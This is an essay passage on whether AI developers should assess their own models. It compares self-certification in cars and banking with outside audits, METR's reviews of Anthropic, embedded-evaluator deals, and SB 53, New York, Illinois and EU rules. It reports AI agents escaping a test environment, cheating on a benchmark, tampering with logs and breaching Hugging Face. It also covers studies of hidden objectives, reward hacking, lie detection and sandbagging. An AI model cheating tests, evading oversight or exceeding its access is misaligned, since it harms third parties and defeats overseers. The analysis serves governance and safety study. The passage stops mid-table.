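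The disclosure duty eventually helped, because leaving the software off the list was a violation and made the case much easier to prove. But the list stayed false for six years because nobody checked it against a car on the road. The engineers who finally did needed only cars that anyone could buy and equipment that Volkswagen did not control, without the company's documents or permission.

### Where self-certification works tolerably well

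The same Passat needed a government certificate for its exhaust but not for its brakes, seat belts or airbags. Since the 1960s, American carmakers have certified their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration does not approve vehicles in advance. It buys some new cars from dealers, tests them, and can order a recall if they fail or turn out to be dangerous.

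American road deaths have fallen from about 5.5 per 100 million miles driven in 1966 to between 1 and 1.5 in recent years, which shows that cars can become far safer under self-certification. Better roads, wider use of seat belts and laws against drunk driving account for much of the fall, so it doesn't prove that self-certification is as good as official approval.

The system has sometimes failed badly. People at General Motors knew for about a decade before the company's 2014 recall that some of its ignition switches could slip and disable the airbags. The company's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. The airbag maker Takata gave carmakers false test data about inflators that could explode. In both cases, however, evidence from wrecked cars and from injured people and their lawyers eventually exposed the defective part.

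The European Union relies on self-certification for many ordinary products. The maker of a kettle tests it, compiles a technical file, signs a declaration that it complies with the law, and attaches the CE mark. Makers of most toys can do the same if they follow the recognised standards. Authorities can demand the file, test samples and order dangerous products off the market. The system works worst for goods that foreign sellers post directly to customers, because authorities and injured buyers often can't reach the seller. Since 2021 the EU has therefore required many products to have a responsible company or representative inside the EU.

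Kettles and car brakes have something in common that bank models and diesel exhaust lack:

| | Do outsiders notice failures? | Is the standard clear? | Can the firm put it right? | Does the firm pay for the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car crash safety | Usually, after accidents | Yes, mostly set tests | Yes, by recall | Yes, through lawsuits |
| Low-risk EU products | Usually, in daily use | Mostly | Yes, by withdrawal | Yes, if the law can reach it |
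| Bank risk models | Only after years of defaults | Partly | Only by raising more capital | Partly, because others share the losses |
| Boeing's MCAS | Only in a crash | Yes, but it missed the danger | Yes, but too late for 346 people | Yes, afterwards |
| Volkswagen's exhaust | Not without instruments | Yes | Yes, by recall or buyback | Only once caught |

Volkswagen faced stricter official control over its exhaust than over its brakes, yet it cheated on the exhaust. Drivers notice at once when their brakes fail and blame the maker, but they don't notice dirty exhaust and may even prefer the better performance that comes with it. The formal procedure mattered less than whether anyone outside the company would discover the truth and have a reason to complain.

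AI models have faults of both kinds. If a chatbot gives wrong answers about tax, customers will notice, and the developer can correct it within days. The developer could reasonably certify that sort of quality itself. The pathogen example fails every test in the table. Nobody outside the company would notice that the model was more dangerous than reported until someone misused it, the company set its own threshold, the damage could not be undone, and liability would be a weak deterrent.

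### Quiet successes and undiscovered failures

The Boeing and Volkswagen cases are well known because self-assessment failed, and committees don't investigate companies whose test reports were accurate. Suppose 1,000 firms assess themselves, 20 mislead the regulator, and the regulator catches 5 of those. The public will hear of five scandals and no successes, and may conclude that self-assessment never works, although 98 per cent of firms were honest. But someone who counts only proven cases will put the failure rate at 0.5 per cent, when it is 2 per cent. We can't tell from the scandals alone which error is larger.

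Aviation shows how much the famous cases leave out. In 2004 the GAO, Congress's auditor, estimated that people outside the FAA did more than 90 per cent of its certification work. Between February 2009 and January 2025, large American passenger airlines had no crash that killed more than one passenger, while flying aircraft that manufacturers' own employees had largely certified. Those employees worked under detailed standards, and every serious accident led to a public investigation, so the record supports closely supervised delegation rather than self-certification in general.

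Outside assessors also miss serious problems, so it would be unfair to compare the worst cases of self-assessment with a perfect outside assessor. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while a German testing organisation, which PIP paid, certified its quality system. PIP knew when the auditors were coming and hid the evidence. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptures.

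The German bank study largely avoids this problem. It covers every large loan from all 45 banks that used their own models, and nobody chose those banks for their misconduct. Behn and colleagues also cite three studies that confirm their findings in other settings. Researchers may still prefer to study places where they expect cheating, and journals may prefer to publish studies that find it. Even so, this is the best evidence here on what an ordinary firm does, and it points to moderate, widespread bias rather than lies by a few firms.

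Regulators could measure how often self-assessments are wrong by checking a random sample. If they checked 100 and found no fault, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 in 100 were wrong. That might be good enough for kettles, which come in thousands of varieties. But if ten AI developers each released four major models a year, regulators could check all 40 assessments, find no fault, and the failure rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent. It would therefore take many years for a good record alone to justify trusting developers to assess their most dangerous models.

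## What AI developers can hand over and what outsiders can do with it

A biased developer may still be the best judge of its model if nobody else can get or understand what it knows. In the release example, disclosure beats delegation only if the assessor's typical error is smaller than the developer's bias. That error depends on what the developer can pass on: its documents and test results, the model itself, its staff's explanations, and the skill gained from long work with the model. By December 2026, outsiders had worked with some of each.

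### Documents and test results

Files such as score sheets, usage data and safety meeting records are the easiest thing to hand over. A developer can write reports even about models it never releases. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues proposed disclosures for such models in April 2026. A regulator that received them would at least know that a model existed, and could ask for the tests behind the company's claims.

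Outsiders can use a developer's non-public material to review its claims about risk. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, did this for part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic argued there that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the non-public material, some of it from an earlier review, included five passages missing from a public report, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

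Anthropic's argument relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". An outsider can catch that sort of mistake only by seeing the individual answers.

METR concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate, and that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen nothing else. But it accepted that the risk was very low, because its own tests and the lack of public reports of trouble after the model's release supported that conclusion. A reader who saw only the conclusion would not have known that Anthropic's argument for it was poor.

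In its next report, in August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

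METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic and METR had much of the same evidence and differed over a borderline case, where a small bias is most likely to change the conclusion.

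Files contain only what the company recorded and chose to send. An assessment that relies on them ranks near the bottom of the assurance scale that Brundage and colleagues propose, where auditors can draw conclusions mainly about one particular system. At the second level, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and examine risks across the whole company. In the pathogen example, an auditor at the lowest level could judge whether the trial that produced the 1.6 was sound, but an auditor at the second level would be more likely to learn that there had been another trial.

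### The model and its internals

A developer can let outsiders question a model and read its answers. It can also show them the hidden layers, the intermediate numbers the model computes between question and answer. Or it can hand over the model's training data and its weights, the numbers that make up the model itself. Developers resist each step more strongly than the last, so it is useful to know what an assessor gains from each.

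Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated three audits while varying access to the model, the number of queries and computing power. For each audit they trained a probe, a small neural network that stood in for the auditor, and measured computing power by its size. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. Higher levels added the model's confidence, then its hidden layers, starting with the one closest to the answer and working back towards the question.

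The first audit measured a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. A model that gives one group an average score of 0.6 and the other 0.5 has a gap of 0.1. The second looked for swapped answers, where the auditor asks about one input and the developer sends back the model's answer to another. The third used the probe to detect whether a language model's reply was a lie. The researchers took the lies from an existing collection, in which the models had hidden instructions to deceive.

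The table shows how much each resource helped. The first audit's results are errors in the estimated gap, so lower is better. The other two audits' scores run from 0.5, which is no better than guessing, to 1. A score of 0.9 means that a probe gives a lie a higher suspicion rating than an honest reply nine times out of ten.

| | Fairness gap | Swapped answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
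| More access | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Score starts at 0.50, then gains 0.08 from the confidence figure, 0.06 from the last hidden layer and 0.05 from the first | Score gains 0.13 from the hidden layer nearest the answer, and at most 0.01 from each further layer |
| More queries | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10, except with small probes | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Score gains 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them |
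| Larger probe | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 | Rarely helps | Score gains at most 0.035 with the most data |

Access helped little with the fairness gap because the gap depends only on the model's answers. An auditor who collects enough answers for both groups can calculate the two averages without knowing how the model produced each answer.

Suppose instead that an auditor asks a bank's model about one loan applicant, and the bank returns the model's answer for another. A bare "no" looks the same for every applicant, so the auditor could detect the swap only by already knowing the model's real answer. With only such answers, the probe did no better than guessing, however many queries it had. The first hidden layer is closest to the question and probably still carries traces of the applicant the model processed, which may not match the person the auditor asked about. Goyal and colleagues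 add that a developer can easily change an answer but would find it harder to fake several layers of numbers that lead up to it.

By the same reasoning, an assessor who wants to repeat the pathogen trial may not need the hidden layers. The disputed ratio measures what novices achieve with the model's answers, so the assessor mainly needs novices, microbiologists and the right version of the model. Access to the model's internals would be valuable if the assessor suspected that the model had performed below its ability during the test, or that the company had supplied answers from a safer model.

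More queries can sometimes make up for less access to a model's internals. In the lie audit, 3,000 replies without any hidden layer gave a score of 0.90, close to the 0.92 from 100 replies with one layer. Combining the two gave 0.98. A developer that refuses to show its model's internals could therefore partly compensate by allowing many more tests. How well this works varies by model. From the text alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but only 0.78 on a model from the French company Mistral.

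The study has limits, since two of its audits used tiny models with five inputs each. The lie detector also worked badly on kinds of lies it had not been trained on, where its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie, it did no better than guessing on two of the models. More training examples tended to make this slightly worse. So an assessor might get everything it asked for and still miss a deceptive model. The developer's own staff would have the same trouble if they used the same tools, so this is a weak argument for leaving the judgement to them.

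In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the scoring system used in its training. They then asked four teams, who didn't know this, to find out what the model was trying to do. The three teams with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed.

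That is a small sample, and the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so their success doesn't show which mattered more. But none of the teams had long experience with the model. If an outsider with the right materials can discover something a model's makers deliberately hid, much of what insiders know must be recoverable from the model and its records.

When outsiders get access also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who see only the final version of a model get access too late. It cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo traces the problem to a much earlier stage of development. Apollo has an interest in this argument, because it wants to be the outsider with earlier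 access. Still, a company that uses a model internally for months before release exposes itself and others to risk during that time, whatever the result of the final test.

### Explanations and skill

Staff can tell an assessor why a result looks odd, which records exist and what the company considered but didn't try. In the pathogen example, a scientist might explain that the 2.3 came from two experts who had misread the scoring guide. The scientist could say this even if it weren't true, but the assessor would then know which plans to score again and could check the explanation against the new scores.

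The largest test of this so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

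METR writes that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about how to interpret the evidence, so a supporter of self-assessment cannot easily blame this wide range on the outsiders' inexperience. The insiders' experience might still give them a clearer answer than outsiders have on narrower questions, such as whether a particular trial went wrong.

Skill is the hardest thing to transfer, but an assessor can learn some of it by working alongside people who have it. Suppose that in the release example the developer's bias is 0.1 and a new assessor is typically wrong by 0.15. The public would then do better to let the developer decide. If six months at the company reduce the assessor's error to 0.06, the public would do better with the assessor, provided the work doesn't cost too much. This favours long appointments, although an assessor who spends years with one developer may come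 to see things as its staff do.

Assessors can also hire people who used to work for developers. Brundage and colleagues would allow this only after a cooling-off period. They would also require one before auditors go to work for developers, so that auditors don't go easy on a company that might soon employ them.

### Expertise, trade secrets and theft

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues argue in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024) that disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing all face technical and institutional limits, including governments' shortage of people who understand AI. An agency that lacks this expertise may collect the score sheets without being able to tell whether the scientists' explanation of the 2.3 makes sense.

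But the agency can rely on assessors outside government. METR's reviews show that a small nonprofit can find real faults in a leading developer's reasoning. The agency would still need enough expertise to tell good assessors from bad ones. Brundage and colleagues suggest a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", like the board that oversees American companies' financial auditors. The nonprofit could withdraw an assessor's accreditation, and the government would have to approve its standards. Far fewer officials would then need to understand AI in depth. But assessors are scarce too, and by November METR was working with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

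Developers more often object that disclosure would expose their trade secrets. This is a strong argument against publishing everything but a weaker one against showing it to an assessor, because companies already show secrets in confidence to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their systems. Brundage and colleagues propose similar precautions for AI, such as letting only some of the auditors see certain material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise records that are too sensitive for any outsider to read.

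Confidentiality can still hide evidence of danger, because that evidence sometimes consists of company secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites an unnamed person familiar with the companies' past dealings with evaluators, who said this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. Anthropic, for example, let METR publish the main conclusions of its October assessment but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the details could help other developers move faster. An assessment of how fast a company is improving its models is bound to involve its methods for doing so.

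Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that a trusted assessor may not be enough, because nobody has yet settled how to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An assessor therefore has no agreed standard to check a company's claims against. A financial auditor's confidential work is easier to trust because accountants largely agree on what a correct set of books looks like. Before similar standards can develop for AI, researchers need to see the evidence and argue about it.

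A compromise seems possible for the pathogen trial. The company could publish the two ratios and the number of trials, since they would give rivals little help. It could share the prompts and the novices' plans with the assessor alone, since they might help someone build a weapon. Dividing the information this way is harder when the disputed fact is a training method.

One objection to giving outsiders copies of a model is that each copy gives thieves another target. Suppose thieves have a 2 per cent chance each year of stealing the weights from the developer, and a 5 per cent chance of stealing them from each smaller organisation that holds a copy. Giving one assessor a copy raises the total risk to about 7 per cent, and giving copies to three raises it to about 16 per cent. If the assessors instead work on the developer's machines, the risk stays much closer to 2 per cent.

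Assessors do attract attackers. METR (2026) reported that in March 2026 thieves stole a key that let them run publicly available models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point it had accidentally exposed. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

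An assessor may be able to answer many questions without a copy of the weights. In the lie audit, nearly all the benefit of access came from a single hidden layer, which a developer could supply from its own computers. Any kind of access carries some risk, though. Goyal and colleagues point out that people have used ordinary queries to extract models' training data and copy their abilities.

### What outsiders know and developers don't

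An assessor that works with several developers can compare them. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. No participant could have examined the other three companies' models this way. Such an assessor would know, for instance, if one company had reported pathogen trials using only one prompting method while its rivals had all repeated theirs with several.

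Comparing a company's scores with those of other developers can also raise doubts that its own scores would not. Using the scores of Anthropic's models alone, METR estimated that they had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR suggests two possible reasons for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. These explanations have different implications for how fast Anthropic's models are really improving.

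The companies' efforts to protect their secrets could end such comparisons. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion would stop evaluators from working inside two companies at the same time. An assessment organisation could still send a separate team to each company, but the teams would need permission to share what they learn.

Governments may have classified information about threats. Suppose an intelligence agency knows that a group has obtained a dangerous virus but hasn't learned how to keep it stable. A model that is poor at most of biology but good at that step would be much more dangerous than its average score suggests. The developer could not know what the group lacks unless the agency told it, and the agency may be unable to do so without revealing its source. The agency could instead ask a government assessor to test the model on that step.

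### Who chooses the assessors and who may redact

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both began to let evaluators work inside their companies. No law required this, so the companies could choose the assessors and negotiate the terms. Earlier access was much more restricted. After the Hugging Face incident, three METR researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices in August. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public.

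In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working inside them would take secrets to rivals, and one measure they discussed was having employees watch the evaluators.

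*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that until at least 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators published. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators until they were familiar with its models. OpenAI denied seeking a say over entire reports. It normally cuts confidential details, and evaluators may tell readers if the cuts are large.

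A week later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. The company said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help people with bad intentions. It therefore wants evaluators to see the information and publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the six evaluators have company equipment and a place to work. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require some redactions.

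OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has access only to what its assignment requires. METR, for example, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR may set its own priorities within that run.

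The table compares three of the arrangements. The terms for Apollo come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and from passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). The terms for Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, come from its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
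|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
| What the company may redact | Certain sensitive findings | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
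| Other limits on publication | No company veto | Nothing from talks with staff, unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

In the pathogen example, the rule about staff would mean that if an employee mentioned the 2.3 to Apollo over lunch, Apollo could not publish it on that basis alone. It could look for the score sheets, if it had access to them, or ask OpenAI to confirm the remark. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions. The rule stops careless or mistaken remarks from being published as fact, but it also gives the company some control over the use of what its staff say informally, which is the evidence it is least able to edit.

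All three assessors may tell readers when restrictions have affected their work. METR used this right in November, when it published a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers of such a list know roughly what is missing, so a company can't make a partial account look complete. But METR began that assessment two months before Anthropic announced its new October terms, when the company could still redact any non-public information. Readers will need further reports to judge whether the new terms lead to fewer redactions.

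Critics consider OpenAI's programme too narrow. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised access at the level of an employee, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the company has fallen far short of this. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can request more, which OpenAI may refuse, and it will publish both its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Mowshowitz also thinks OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise, but he welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors.

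*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is sensible for a weakness that attackers could exploit at once, but it makes less sense when assessors find that a company ignored its own safety threshold, because a software update can't fix that.

The assessors differ in how much they depend on the companies. METR's only compensation from Anthropic for its October assessment was free use of Anthropic's models, and Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI. Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, and has acknowledged that such work should not operate this way. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's role to contract work.

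An assessor that refuses payment has one less reason to be lenient, but it still needs the company's goodwill if it wants to be invited back. Each member of Transluce's team also needs OpenAI's approval, although OpenAI says it screens them only for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The AI companies have mainly changed how much their chosen assessors can see, whereas the regulator and the researchers in Gujarat changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked their work.

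Under OpenAI's agreement with Transluce, the full, unredacted report will go to one reader that the company's managers did not pick for the occasion, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes directly to the committee. If Transluce found a result like the 2.3 in a model that OpenAI used only internally, the committee would learn about it, but the public would not.

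## Who must disclose what to whom under current AI rules

METR, Transluce and the other assessors work inside AI companies by invitation. The law requires less of developers than they accept in these voluntary arrangements, especially in the United States, and laws that look alike can have quite different requirements. We can compare these laws by asking who produces the evidence about a model's safety, whether the developer must hand over that evidence or only its conclusions, who receives it, who judges it, and what the penalty is for a false or missing report.

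### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Most of the duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without human supervision, or a model that evades human control.

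When such a company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how much it involved outside evaluators.

SB 53, which California calls a transparency law, mainly requires developers to publish their own assessments of themselves. Under it, the company in the pathogen example would design the trial, choose the threshold of 2, judge its own model against it and publish a summary. Nobody outside the company would be entitled to the score sheets or to special access to the model, and a company that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so.

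The company might not even have to mention the 2.3. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The company's scientists sincerely believe a scoring error explains the 2.3, so a court might well accept a report that left it out. The company can also remove trade secrets and dangerous details from what it publishes, but it must describe and justify the cuts as far as it safely can and keep the full version for five years.

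Unlike pure self-certification, the act binds a company to its own framework, so a large developer that sets a threshold and then ignores it breaks the law. But the company may change the framework. After seeing the 2.3, it could raise its threshold to 3, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. Readers would at least see the change and could ask what prompted it.

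The public gets no report on models that a company uses internally. Instead, the company sends a confidential summary of its risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that the office does not receive the underlying test data and has no independent way to check what the company tells it.

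SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing employees who tell the attorney general about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act, but it protects only those responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. The scientists who ran the pathogen trial would probably qualify. A programmer who happened to see the number would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. If a protected employee shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

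Earlier versions of the bill were stronger. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that, to address opponents' concerns, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, they also reduced the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and made the risk assessments of internal models confidential.

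### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and the legislature has since amended, takes effect in January 2027. Its duties are nearly identical to California's, and it also requires summaries. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also register with the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew their registration every two years.

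Illinois followed in July 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three laws share a template, but Illinois also requires an independent audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a shift from transparency to verification, because the earlier laws rely on documents that developers write about themselves.

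Illinois's audits start in January 2028, but they will probably verify less than readers might expect. Each year, the developer must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). According to a summary of the law by Carahsoft, a technology supplier, the auditor checks compliance with the developer's own framework and may have no financial interest in the developer. But the developer still picks the auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did under the old system.

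In the pathogen example, an Illinois auditor would check whether the company had run the tests it promised in its framework and applied its threshold of 2. The auditor wouldn't have to judge whether 2 is a safe threshold. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists access requirements among the act's provisions, so the auditor might still come across the 2.3 in the records.

Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary of the audit and a redacted report. Both also go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, as do incident reports. According to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), developers have 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

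### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives officials more direct access to evidence. A developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market must keep technical documentation and supply it to officials on request. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses "systemic risk". Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees such models.

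If the Commission doubts a developer's account, Articles 91 and 92 let it go further:

1. Under Article 91 it can demand the developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose and specify what the developer has to supply.
2. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Act's scientific panel.
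3. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and can demand access to the model through an interface or by other technical means, including access to source code.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can fine a developer that refuses access or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. In the pathogen example, if the Commission asked for the results of every trial of the model's biological abilities, it could fine the company for an incomplete answer that left out the 2.3. If it asked only for the documents behind the published figure, the company could answer in full without mentioning the other trial. Under Article 92, however, experts could repeat the trial and obtain their own ratio.

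A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, sets out how developers can meet the Act's requirements. Before putting a systemic-risk model on the market, a signatory prepares a detailed report for the AI Office. The report must include test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so the AI Office gets some of the underlying evidence without asking. Signatories must also use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe or they cannot find any evaluators after searching.

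The developer makes most of the judgements here too. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes that signatories define their own risk tiers and decide how much risk is acceptable. They also decide whether a change to a model is large enough to require an updated report. The detailed report is due only on release, so for a model that never goes on the market, the AI Office mainly receives the company's general safety framework.

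European officials can therefore overrule a developer's verdict, but only if they first suspect something and have the expertise to follow it up.

### California's rules for auditors

In September 2026 California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors, Fox-Sowell (2026) reports in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess AI models. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

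*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that worked on the bills, explains how they fit together. Under SB 813, a state agency convenes working groups to write standards and procedures. Under AB 1405, only registered auditors may offer or conduct AI audits. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system for the state.

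These laws regulate people who want to audit, but neither gives an auditor the right to inspect a developer. Their value depends on other rules that require developers to use auditors. Illinois has such a rule, so the developers it covers may hire auditors registered by California.

Registration could keep out lenient or incompetent auditors. But if California interpreted "audit" broadly, it could also hinder uninvited testers, like the engineers who put instruments on Volkswagen's cars. An academic who buys a subscription to a model and publishes its failures should not need the state's permission.

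### When a regulator has to know before it can ask

Suppose a company trains a powerful model for its own researchers and tells nobody. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes a circular problem that can then stop a regulator:

1. The regulator may demand records only if the law covers the company and its model.
2. Whether the law covers them depends on facts such as how much computing power the company used, what the model can do and how staff use it.
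3. Only the company knows those facts.
4. The regulator cannot make the company reveal them until it has established that the law applies.

AIREA, the federal proposal, would entitle officials to a developer's code, training data and weights on request. Officials would know to ask about a model on sale, because outsiders can see it. But a company could break the law for years by keeping quiet about an internal model, and officials would learn of it only if an employee talked or the company eventually released the model.

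Vague wording leaves companies to decide when some of their duties apply. SB 53 and the New York law call for a company to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. The company also decides when it has changed a model enough to require a new disclosure. It might assess a model in January, then retrain it a little every day and connect it to more of its systems. By March the model could be far more capable, even though no single change was large enough to report.

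Officials can identify frontier AI companies more easily than frontier models. Very few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and any competent official could name most of them. New York's register will list the rest. But the register won't show which models the companies run internally or how capable those models are.

The EU comes closer to solving this by requiring a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed, or will cross, the computing threshold, even if no one has asked. But a company that never intended to offer the model in Europe might argue that the Act didn't apply to it. Lawmakers could avoid that argument by making developers register every training run above a certain size before it starts, much as drug companies must tell the Food and Drug Administration about a trial.

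### The breach of Hugging Face

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test of these rules because it involved a model the public had never seen. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies the model mainly responsible as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. SB 53 requires public reports only for models that a company makes available to others, so OpenAI did not have to publish one for the prototype. At most, the state could have expected a brief mention in a confidential quarterly summary.

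Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, each in its own isolated environment, communicated through an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on every task in ExploitGym, the test they were taking. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheating, and some tried to tamper with logs. About 700 later took part in the attack, according to the Facultad de Ingeniería del Ejército's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*.

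Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. This information existed inside the company for weeks before the Hugging Face breach, and no American law clearly required OpenAI to share it.

Whether OpenAI had to report even the attack itself depends on SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, which has four parts:

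| What the company must report | Does the breach fit? |
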